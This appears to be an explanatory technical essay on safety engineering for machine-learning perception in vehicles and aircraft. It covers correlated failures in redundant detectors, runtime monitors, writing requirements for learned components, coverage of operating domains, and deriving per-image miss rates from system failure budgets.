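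This rule concerns only rigour. Suppose a carmaker buys two pedestrian detectors, one using a camera and the other lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and both suppliers work to level B. ISO 26262 does not cover functional insufficiencies, so the carmaker could follow the rule correctly and still not know how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian. It needs a failure budget for these shared misses, with evidence about the two detectors together.

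*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) recommended redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them would reveal a failure, although this would not detect cases where both miss the same pedestrian.

### What shared failures do to the sum

The two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that defeats both, these common-cause failures happen 50 times per million demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance about 0.9 times per million. Both channels therefore fail together about 51 times per million demands, about 50 times the one per million that independence would give.

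Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels with the same small failure probability *p*:

P(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two channels' failures, which is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With *ρ* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.001, the formula gives the same 51 per million. Making both channels ten times more reliable would cut joint failures a hundredfold if the channels failed independently, but only about tenfold with *ρ* = 0.05.

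The formula also undermines the saving in tests from treating the channels as independent. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that joint failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million demands without a failure. If the channels are independent, fewer than 4,000 demands for each would be enough. But that shortcut works only if the correlation is about 0.001 or less, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating such a low correlation takes about as much data as the direct test. To use the shortcut, the manufacturer therefore needs a reason besides test results to believe that the channels are independent.

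### Do learned parts fail on the same inputs?

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same pictures, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training pictures reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different network design or different starting values made almost no difference. The team also tried rewarding networks for making different errors. On the letters, this brought the correlation below 0.3, but only by lowering average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

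Different views of the object helped more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.25. These are toy tasks, with error rates far above what is acceptable in a car, so the correlations may not carry over to rare failures. If the correlation were also 0.25 for channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, adding a second channel would reduce failures only by a factor of four.

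Real sensors give similar results. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same road scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6% and the lidar detector 39.8%. If their misses had been independent, 21.3% of the objects would have been missed by both detectors. The actual share was 31.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between their misses.

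Distance explains part of this, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. Within 10 metres, one detector missed 18.7% of objects and the other missed 15.6%. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation at that range is about 0.16, much lower than for two networks processing the same images. But if two channels each failed once in 1,000, the same correlation would still produce about 160 joint failures per million.

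Physical obstruction probably accounts for some of the rest. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared how well three camera detectors and three lidar detectors detected pedestrians. The camera detectors depended more on distance and apparent size, and the lidar detectors more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. Designers hope for this kind of difference, but all six detectors did better when more of the pedestrian was visible, and someone stepping out from behind a van is hard for any sensor on the car to detect.

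Shared causes of failure can also come from how suppliers build their models. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that simultaneous errors created substantial combined risk, particularly where models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to their own task). Two separate suppliers can therefore deliver parts with the same weakness because both started from the same public dataset.

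They can also share a mistake because they worked from the same specification. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

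These were ordinary programs written by AI, so the rates don't measure how often trained detectors fail, but the results show which failures redundancy removes. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. More than half of the original average came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs could always outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members had the same error.

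A fault can enter between the sensors and the models. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a calibration fault shifts one sensor's measurements relative to those of the other sensors while each sensor still appears to work normally, and that a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it.

The manufacturer should therefore budget separately for joint failures. If it permits ten joint failures per million demands, and each channel fails once in 1,000, the correlation between their failures must stay below about 0.009. Neither supplier can demonstrate this alone, because each has only its own part to test. The manufacturer has to keep this requirement, because it can run both parts on the same inputs.

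### Pairing a learned part with a monitor

A second part can also check the first. A runtime monitor tracks a part in use and, when something seems wrong, cuts off that part's output or switches to a backup. Because the monitor can be simple, engineers can develop it to the strictest level and the complicated part to a lower one.

Fenn and colleagues reviewed how well the usual architectural patterns in aviation suit learned components. The table shows the main patterns for a function that needs level A overall.

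| Pattern | How it works | Possible levels | Difficulty with a learned part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single channel | The learned part works alone | Learned part A | Likely to be acceptable only where safety requirements are minimal |
| Monitor | A simpler part blocks wrong outputs | Monitor A, learned part C | The monitor must recognise a wrong output, and blocking it leaves the aircraft without the function |
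| Backup | A simpler part takes over after a failure | Backup A, learned part C | The learned part must notice its own failure |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor switches to a backup | Monitor, switch and backup A, learned part C | The monitor must catch every dangerous failure |
| Input partitioning | Each channel handles a different range of inputs | All channels A | The levels cannot be reduced, because only one channel handles any given input |

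Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for runtime assurance. First, the learned part must still reach level C, and the designers may claim the reduction to that level only once in the whole aircraft design. Second, the monitor must correctly detect all of the learned part's failure conditions in all operating conditions. Third, no failure of the learned part may disable the monitor. Isolating the learned part and the monitor from each other could satisfy the third condition, but they consider it unclear whether a learned component can satisfy the first two.

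The boundary between the parts also affects the levels. If the monitor receives pictures that the learned component's software has cropped and brightened, a mistake in that software can corrupt the input to both the monitor and the learned component. The software then needs level A too, or the monitor needs its own supply of data.

Some designs proposed for cars do not transfer to aircraft. One replaces an uncertain estimate, such as how slippery the road is, with a worst-case value, and some versions tolerate more uncertainty when the situation looks less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this gives up the safety margin that aviation rules require for unforeseen conditions. Another design enlarges every box a detector draws to ensure that it contains the whole object, but this does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

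### What the monitor's own errors cost

A monitor can miss a failure, and it can also raise a false alarm. If the learned part fails with probability *p*, the monitor misses a fraction *m* of those failures, it raises a false alarm with probability *f*, and a fraction *h* of unnecessary interventions cause harm, then

P(dangerous outcome) ≈ *pm* + *fh*

This assumes that every missed failure is dangerous and that the intervention works whenever the monitor catches a failure. The fraction *m* has to be measured on cases where the learned part really failed. A monitor that catches 99% of artificial faults may do far worse on the pictures the detector gets wrong, because it may get them wrong too.

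Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested such a monitor in a driving simulator. It required the detector to report a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang point out that, with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. By the same method, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%.

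Suppose that the detector fails in one run in 1,000 and that one unnecessary emergency stop in 100 causes a collision. With a miss rate of 2 in 31, the monitor reduces uncaught failures from 1,000 to about 65 per million runs. If the false-alarm rate were really 3.6%, unnecessary stops would cause another 360 collisions per million runs, and most of the danger would come from the monitor. The budget therefore has to include both kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other.

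In the two missed failures, the detector reported a pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, with high confidence, which the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never get the label "statue". But the rule as written refers to what the object truly is, and that information is available in a simulator but not to a car on the road, which has only its sensors and detector.

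The basic difficulty with monitoring perception is that the monitor may have to do the same task as the learned component it checks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, contrasts an industrial robot with a car. A robot that must not hit people can stop whenever a laser measures an obstacle closer than its braking distance. Its monitor is simple because it treats every obstacle alike. A car that did the same would brake for far too many things, so its monitor has to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, which is the task that needed a learned component in the first place.

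The survey sorts the situations a monitor may have to deal with, and they differ greatly in difficulty:

- Sensor defects such as noise or dead pixels have specific detection methods, and a backup sensor can help.
- An object of a kind absent from training, such as a dog in front of a model with no category for dogs, calls for a model that can reject an input as unknown.
- Familiar things in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned lorry, are harder, because cleaning up the picture or switching sensors does not help.
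- Deliberate attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors as well.
- Ordinary mistakes on ordinary pictures give no sign that anything is unusual.

Much of the research is about detecting inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test of a monitor, because a model can be right about an unusual picture and wrong about a familiar one. They would judge monitors by how many of the model's wrong outputs they catch, which is also the figure needed for the failure budget. Fenn and colleagues add that many monitors for unusual inputs are also trained models. A supplier who delivers one must then justify a second learned component, this time at the strictest level.

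### AI parts with no integrity level

Many parts have no integrity level. ISO 26262 marks a part QM, for "quality management", when the risk from its malfunctions is too low for level A. The supplier's normal quality procedures are then enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that engineers often take QM to mean harmless, and that this is wrong for AI parts because their functional insufficiencies can also cause harm.

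The example is a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver, who remains responsible, takes both hands off the wheel. An AI-based perception module helps to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. In the accident scenario, the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the module wrongly places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something, even though no component has broken.

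Abbaspour and colleagues rate severity at 2 out of 3 (severe injuries, survival probable), exposure at 2 out of 4 (low probability) and controllability at 2 out of 3 (normally controllable), which gives QM in ISO 26262's rating table. Under ISO 21448, developers must still assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, because severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the criterion and derive requirements to reduce it.

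The central claim follows from what the two standards cover. An integrity level reflects the harm that malfunctions could cause, so a part rated QM, which has no integrity level, can still cause harm if it works as designed but performs too poorly. A carmaker that left AI parts out of its analysis because they were rated QM would be making a mistake.

The example supports the claim less than it seems to, because the QM rating is doubtful. The rating relies on drivers being responsible for using the system only on suitable roads, but Abbaspour and colleagues also say that drivers may not know which roads are suitable. Under the same table, raising either exposure or controllability by one grade would give level A. A reader could therefore conclude that the engineers should have rated the part more strictly.

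Werling and colleagues had described a similar remedy for a lane-keeping system a year earlier. A limiter on the steering force gets level D. Gentle drifting out of the lane then usually gets QM, but ISO 21448 can still lead to a limit on how often it happens, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, which road tests can check. The lane-keeping function then has a failure budget but no integrity level, the reverse of how aviation treats software.

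Abbaspour and colleagues likewise limit their module to at most one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. Their example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so a module that just meets its limit is good enough only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event. They give no evidence that drivers, or anything else in the car, would keep the proportion that low.

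## What a requirement on a learned component must state

A supplier cannot promise to detect pedestrians until someone has defined "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would include them, but it would also include bus passengers. Programmers face vague words too, but they must decide what the words mean before they can write the code. The developers of a trained detector can leave that decision to the people who label the images, who then make it separately for each image.

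This vagueness is also a reason to use a learned component. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, say that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related task. They treat the training data as the component's low-level requirements, meaning the detailed instructions from which a programmer would otherwise write the code.

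Engineers can still specify much of what a learned component must do. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the detector must find one, or how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. The car's braking distance and the planner's logic can help engineers set the detection distance and the tolerable number of consecutive errors, but not decide which characteristics define a pedestrian.

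### Partial specification

A partial specification leaves the concept undefined and states some properties that any correct detector must have. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki, uses four kinds of property. The examples in the table are invented, except the one about snow.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary condition | Everything in the class meets it | No pedestrian is four metres tall |
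| Sufficient condition | Anything that meets it is in the class | A red octagon on a roadside post, with the word STOP, is a stop sign |
| Invariant | A change to the picture that must not change the answer | Adding snow |
| Equivariant | A change to the picture that must change the answer to match | Shifting the picture ten pixels left must shift the box ten pixels left |

Once engineers have written these properties formally, a program can use them to generate training pictures. Adding snow to a labelled street scene, for example, gives a new picture that needs no new label. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest splitting the detector into an ordinary program and a trained model. The program handles the pictures that the partial specification is enough to decide and passes the rest to the model.

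A partial specification can leave out the most important behaviour. For example, a detector that never reported a pedestrian would satisfy the height limit, the snow invariant and the shifting rule. A sufficient condition for being a pedestrian would catch this failure, but such conditions are hard to find. The generated pictures also cover only cases similar enough to known ones for the label to carry over. Salay and Czarnecki suggest arguing that other cases are very unlikely to matter for safety. Shahbeigi and Hawkins find it difficult to say how much partial specification is enough.

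### Human performance as the standard

A driver can still recognise a car through some frost on the windscreen. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a requirement that a change to a picture should not affect the model's decisions if it does not affect people's.

To apply this, they needed a measure of how much a picture has changed. The settings of the program that adds the frost would not do, because the same setting can ruin one picture and hardly alter another. They used an existing measure of picture quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which equals 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original and is lower when it is worse. The visual change is

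Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

and it counts as 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the picture. About 2,000 people then took part in experiments on recognising cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness.

The results for frost gave two requirements. The model's accuracy must not fall when Δᵥ is at most 0.84, and the share of its answers that stay the same must not fall when Δᵥ is at most 0.91. Checking whether answers stay the same needs no labels, because it compares the model's answers only with each other. Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers against such requirements and found weaknesses missed by existing methods, which mostly tried changes too small for people to notice.

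Both requirements are relative to the model's performance on unaltered pictures. A model that recognises 60% of cars in clear pictures meets the accuracy requirement if it still recognises 60% through frost, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer meets the other requirement. The supplier therefore also needs an absolute limit. The method also covers only changes to single pictures, so it cannot show whether a detector misses the same pedestrian for a whole second, which is often what matters for braking.

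### Requirements on the training data

If the training data serve as requirements, someone has to check them as carefully as engineers check other requirements. AMLAS, York's guidance for learned components, lists relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy as the properties to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes relevance as how well the data match the operating domain, completeness as how much of that domain they cover, and balance as whether their distribution is appropriate.

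Banks and Ashmore derived a longer list of nine concerns from the checks that aviation engineers make on low-level software requirements. Their fictional example is a drone that uses a neural network to determine whether it is in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The network takes inputs from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor. The training data should include cases where one sensor is wrong, such as an altimeter that reads 100 feet while the other sensors indicate a landing. Recording such cases in real flights could be dangerous, so the developers would have to generate them artificially.

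The data can also be inconsistent. During a very smooth landing in wet conditions, stray reflections can make the altimeter read high while the accelerometers hardly register the landing. The readings then look like those from flight, but the label is "landing". More training would not resolve this, because the inputs lack the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Banks and Ashmore suggest that the drone may need another sensor, so checking the data can lead to a change in the product's design.

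*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the car industry usually specifies large datasets. Some requirements concern the labels, such as a minimum number of different traffic lights, and others concern the conditions, such as how far to drive in each country or how much to record at night. The word "different" matters because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second and follows one pedestrian for 40 seconds produces 1,200 pictures of the same person.

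Inconsistent labels limit what any accuracy figure can mean. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with themselves. Categories of web page are probably vaguer than "pedestrian", but labels for pedestrians who are partly hidden or far away would have the same problem. If labellers disagree about one in 20 of these pedestrians, a requirement to match the labels 99% of the time partly tests whether the detector has copied the labellers' habits.

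Balance is difficult because training and testing need different proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) compares a dataset to a national survey, which needs a representative sample of people. That comparison suits test data, but for training, developers often want more of the rare cases so the model can learn them. Extra rare cases in the test set would distort the measured miss rate. The sign detector that misses about 1.2 signs per 1,000 when 1% of them are in snow would miss 4.8 per 1,000 in a test set where 20% are. The data requirements should therefore state the proportions for each set, and whether to weight the test results to match the proportions on the road.

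### Component or model, performance or robustness

A requirement on a learned component states what the component must deliver to the rest of the product, while a requirement on the model inside it has to be in terms that a developer can train for and measure. For example, a lane detector may have to place a line within 30 centimetres of its true position on the road. If one pixel covers 2 centimetres there, the limit is 15 pixels. But if the component halves the image's width and height before passing it to the model, the limit for the model is 7.5 pixels in the smaller image. A supplier who changes the image size therefore has to change the requirement on the model, even though the requirement on the component stays the same.

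*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an assurance case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. Its top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it within the operational design domain. The requirements on the model appear lower in the case, as part of the support for that claim.

Performance requirements specify how well the model must work in expected conditions, and robustness requirements specify the range of conditions in which it must keep working. In AMLAS, developers write the two separately. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* that the two should be combined, so that each performance requirement lists the conditions in which it applies. Combining them seems better because a model's failure probability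 depends on the conditions.

### A sentence template for learned components

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives the figures for one model from the limit on the whole car. In its example, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. As in the earlier lane-keeping example, a tracker estimates the car's position in its lane from the detector's output.

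A conventional requirement might be that the detector outputs lane positions to the tracker whenever the markings are visible. A detector could meet this requirement even if every position were off by a metre. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore propose a template with more fields. The example in the table uses figures from their case, but its context and confidence are invented.

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
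| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The part of the operational design domain where the requirement applies | On a dry highway by day, |
| Condition | When it applies | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | the lateral error |
| Relation and threshold | The limit | shall not exceed 0.66 metres |
| Number of inputs | How many pictures the limit covers | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
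| Failure probability | How often the component may break the limit | with a failure probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How certain this must be | and 95% confidence |

The confidence field is still unclear because Shahbeigi and colleagues explain it both as how much of the time the condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement. A supplier could read "95%" as permission to exceed the limit for three minutes in every hour, or as a demand for enough test data to be 95% sure of the failure probability.

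The template extends one from FRET, a NASA tool that turns requirements in restricted English into logical formulas. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe FRET as designed for deterministic components, which was accurate for the version they cite. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues have since added a probability field, described in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025).

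Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability in a requirement after the condition, so that it applies only when the condition is met. Suppose a requirement instead reads "with probability 0.99, if a pedestrian steps out, the car brakes", and a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 200. A car that never brakes satisfies this requirement, because on 99.5% of trips no pedestrian steps out.

FRET has no field for statistical confidence. It lets engineers arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, points out that this only organises them. FRET therefore does not show that meeting the child requirements is enough to meet the parent.

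### The chain of figures in the lane-centring case

Shahbeigi and colleagues start with the car and work down to the model:

- The car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The lateral error must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- When the detector finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.
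- The model must have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.
- The mean squared error of the lines it finds must be less than 0.66 metres.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Recall is the share of real lines that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported lines that are real.

The requirements on the component sit between those on the car and those on the model, and they limit false detections, missed lines and long runs of errors. One uses a threshold of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint. Another limits runs of frames without a detected line to fewer than 94 frames. If 94 frames correspond to the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation, the camera takes 100 frames a second, and 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

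A car in the centre of its lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres for imperfect steering. But the requirement does not limit the size of briefer errors, so the detector could be wrong by two metres for 140 frames and still comply. The case assumes a constant speed and a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If that maximum applies to sideways acceleration, the car could cross its 0.95 metres in about 0.8 seconds, well before the error violated the requirement.

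### Checking the figures for the model

Shahbeigi and colleagues limit frames without a detection to 79.8% of the total, so that runs of 94 such frames are rare. This figure follows if frames are independent, because 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, their limit on the probability of one such run. They do not explain how they got that limit from the hourly one. An hour contains 360,000 frames, and a run could start at any of them, so a detector at the 79.8% limit would produce a run of at least 94 about once in 22,000 hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about 18,000 such runs a year, though not all of them would make the car leave its lane.

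Frames are not independent either. The car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, or 29 metres in 94 frames, so a single worn stretch of line could cause the whole run.

For wrong detections, the case does allow for dependence. It uses an initial error rate that grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame for 143 frames. Keeping the final rate below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ supposedly requires an initial rate of at most 0.027, and so an accuracy of at least 0.973. But 1.05¹⁴³ is about 1,070, so under simple compounding the initial rate would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹³.

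A different calculation does give 0.027. It treats each frame's error probability as 5% higher than the previous frame's and multiplies all 143 probabilities together. But this produces impossible probabilities, which exceed 1 from the 76th frame and reach more than 27 by the last. If the probabilities are capped at 1, the same method gives an allowable initial error rate of about 0.24.

Growth of 5% is also far too slow for frames this similar, because the chance of a wrong frame being followed by another would be only 2.8%. If that chance were 95% after every wrong frame, and 2.7% of frames were wrong overall, the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row from any given starting point would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 30,000 times the limit.

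Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, citing protective measures elsewhere in the design and the results of offline validation. This permits about four times as many errors, but they do not say what the measures are or how much each contributes. A supplier therefore could not tell whether the 0.889 figure still applied after the carmaker changed the tracker.

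The recall and precision figures come from combining the 0.798 and 0.027 limits. These limits alone would allow recall as low as 0.88 and precision as low as 0.87, so the stricter figures must depend on some further choice. Even the stricter figures do not keep errors below 2.7%. If every picture contained a line, a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 would miss 90 lines in 1,000 and report about five false ones, an error rate of 9.4%. Its accuracy would be 0.906, so the separate requirement for 0.889 is redundant.

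The limit on the mean squared error has the wrong unit, because squaring an error in metres gives square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed for the car's position. A limit of about 0.44 square metres would match that allowance, but it would still limit only the average, so small errors in some pictures could offset large ones in others.

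The template is more convincing than the numbers. It requires the supplier and the carmaker to specify how many consecutive errors are tolerable, which matters more for lane keeping than average accuracy does. A better requirement on the model would keep the template and limit the number of long runs of errors per hour, and the supplier would test it on continuous drives.

Shahbeigi and colleagues left the full derivations to later work, along with the confidence field, the requirements on the dataset and a general method for other products. No such follow-up seems to have appeared by December 2026.

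### Covering the operational design domain

These figures apply to only one set of conditions, which Shahbeigi and colleagues call a partial operational domain. The developers start with one such domain, for example sunny weather, and then vary the attributes that affect the model. Each partial domain is a tree of attributes such as scenery, weather and traffic. Merging a tree containing sun with one containing rain gives a tree containing both. The developers continue until the merged tree covers everything in the operational design domain relevant to the model. They also record the attributes they left out as irrelevant, so that a reviewer can compare the merged tree with the full domain.

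Merging trees can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose one partial domain has sun and straight roads, and another has rain and bends. The merged tree appears to cover all four combinations of weather and road, but the developers have considered only two. One they missed is rain on a straight road, where a long reflection could look like a lane line.

Covering every combination is rarely practical. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues applied a similar method to factors that can degrade a camera's picture, such as a scratched lens, low light or an unstable power supply. They sorted 22 factors into five groups and listed the possible combinations within each group. This gave 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, 252 in total. But a scratched lens and low light are in different groups, so none of the 252 includes both. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million combinations. The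 researchers leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

Some of the situations lead to requirements that nobody can meet. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues grade a lens scratch as "high" if it impairs object detection, and one of the situations includes a high scratch. A requirement to detect pedestrians correctly in that situation contradicts the definition of "high". The manufacturer would have to exclude badly scratched lenses from the domain and give the car a way to detect them.

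Deciding which attributes are irrelevant is also risky. The lane-centring study gives air temperature as an attribute that may not matter to lane detection, but the camera study lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade the picture. Both judgements may be right, since ordinary temperatures may matter little while extreme ones affect the sensor. A developer who recorded temperature only as irrelevant would lose this distinction.

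Coverage can be complete only relative to a stated list of attributes, values and combinations. It seems fair to call it complete if every attribute of the operational design domain is either in a partial domain or listed as an exclusion with a reason, and if someone has justified each combination left out. If testing reveals another attribute that affects the model, the developers have to extend the list and revise the requirements.

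Even a complete list of operating conditions does not show how often each one occurs, which the supplier needs to know to calculate a failure probability. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* criticises this gap in descriptions that only list attributes, and proposes attaching probabilities to the attributes in a model that people can check against real statistics.

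## From a permitted failure rate to a performance figure for a model

Limits on harm apply per hour, per flight or per demand, but developers score a trained model image by image. A detector that processes ten images a second and misses an object in 10% of them produces 3,600 misses in an hour of continuous use. Whether these cause several crashes or none depends on how often a miss matters, how many in a row the rest of the product can tolerate, and whether misses tend to cluster.

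*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US aviation regulator, gives a recent example of the gap. The system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Its failure could be catastrophic, so it needs level A. The trained model estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Its score is a mean squared error that adds the errors in both, and is about 3.7 on afternoon images and 15.7 at night. If all the error were in the distance, a score of 3.7 could mean that every estimate is 1.9 metres out, or that 99 estimates in 100 are perfect and the other is 19 metres out, which is more than half the width of many runways.

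### Counting errors per hour

The simplest conversion multiplies two numbers. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, work at Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, estimate the crash rate of a self-driving car as

crashes per hour = perception errors per hour × share of time in a dangerous situation

A situation is dangerous if a perception error in it would cause a crash, for example when the car is closing on a slower one. By one calculation from drone recordings of German motorways, cars following others are in such situations about 20% of the time. A car could therefore have at most one serious perception error per 200,000 hours if it is to go a million hours between severe crashes, about eight times as long as human drivers on those roads.

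They also ran the calculation the other way, from measured errors to a crash rate, using a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had three serious misses, which lasted 17 frames in total (a frame is one camera picture or one lidar sweep). They counted these as 17 errors, or 12 per hour, which gives a severe crash every 0.4 hours. Counting them as three errors would give a severe crash every 2.3 hours.

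Neither count is really right, because a miss lasting one frame is usually harmless but one lasting 50 may be fatal. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their model, which treats every frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames has the same effect as 100 misses of five frames each. A better derivation has to define which sequences of misses are dangerous.

### The no-entry sign

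Pai does this for the system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The trained part of that system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000.

The number of images comes from the aircraft's motion. The detector has to find the sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. This leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At ten images a second, a camera would take 12 in that time, which is the number Pai uses.

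A simple program then counts detections. If at least 6 of the 12 images contain one, in any order, it confirms the sign. The system therefore misses a sign when the detector fails on 7 or more images. If it misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are the missed ones. This is the binomial formula. At *p* = 12.4%, it gives exactly the permitted 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 10%, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000.

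So a detector that fails on one image in ten could be good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 approaches. The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The formula would allow about 17% if the program needed only five detections and about 8% if it needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes false warnings more likely, which Pai's derivation doesn't yet cover. He says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

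The result also depends on the formula. Pai took the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial and arrived at a miss rate of 19% with five detections. By the binomial formula, a system with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's limit.

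### How many test images

A measured miss rate of 10% could hide a true rate above 12.4%, so Pai also calculates how many test images the developers need. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to stray from the true average:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest error the developers can accept in the measured rate, and *δ* is the permitted chance of a larger error. Pai sets *ε* to 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and *δ* to 1 in 1,000. These values give a sample size of 26,393 images. A detector that misses 10% of them almost certainly has a true miss rate below 11.2%, a rate that corresponds to about 1 missed sign in 10,000.

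Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so it requires more data than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 7,000 images with the same settings.

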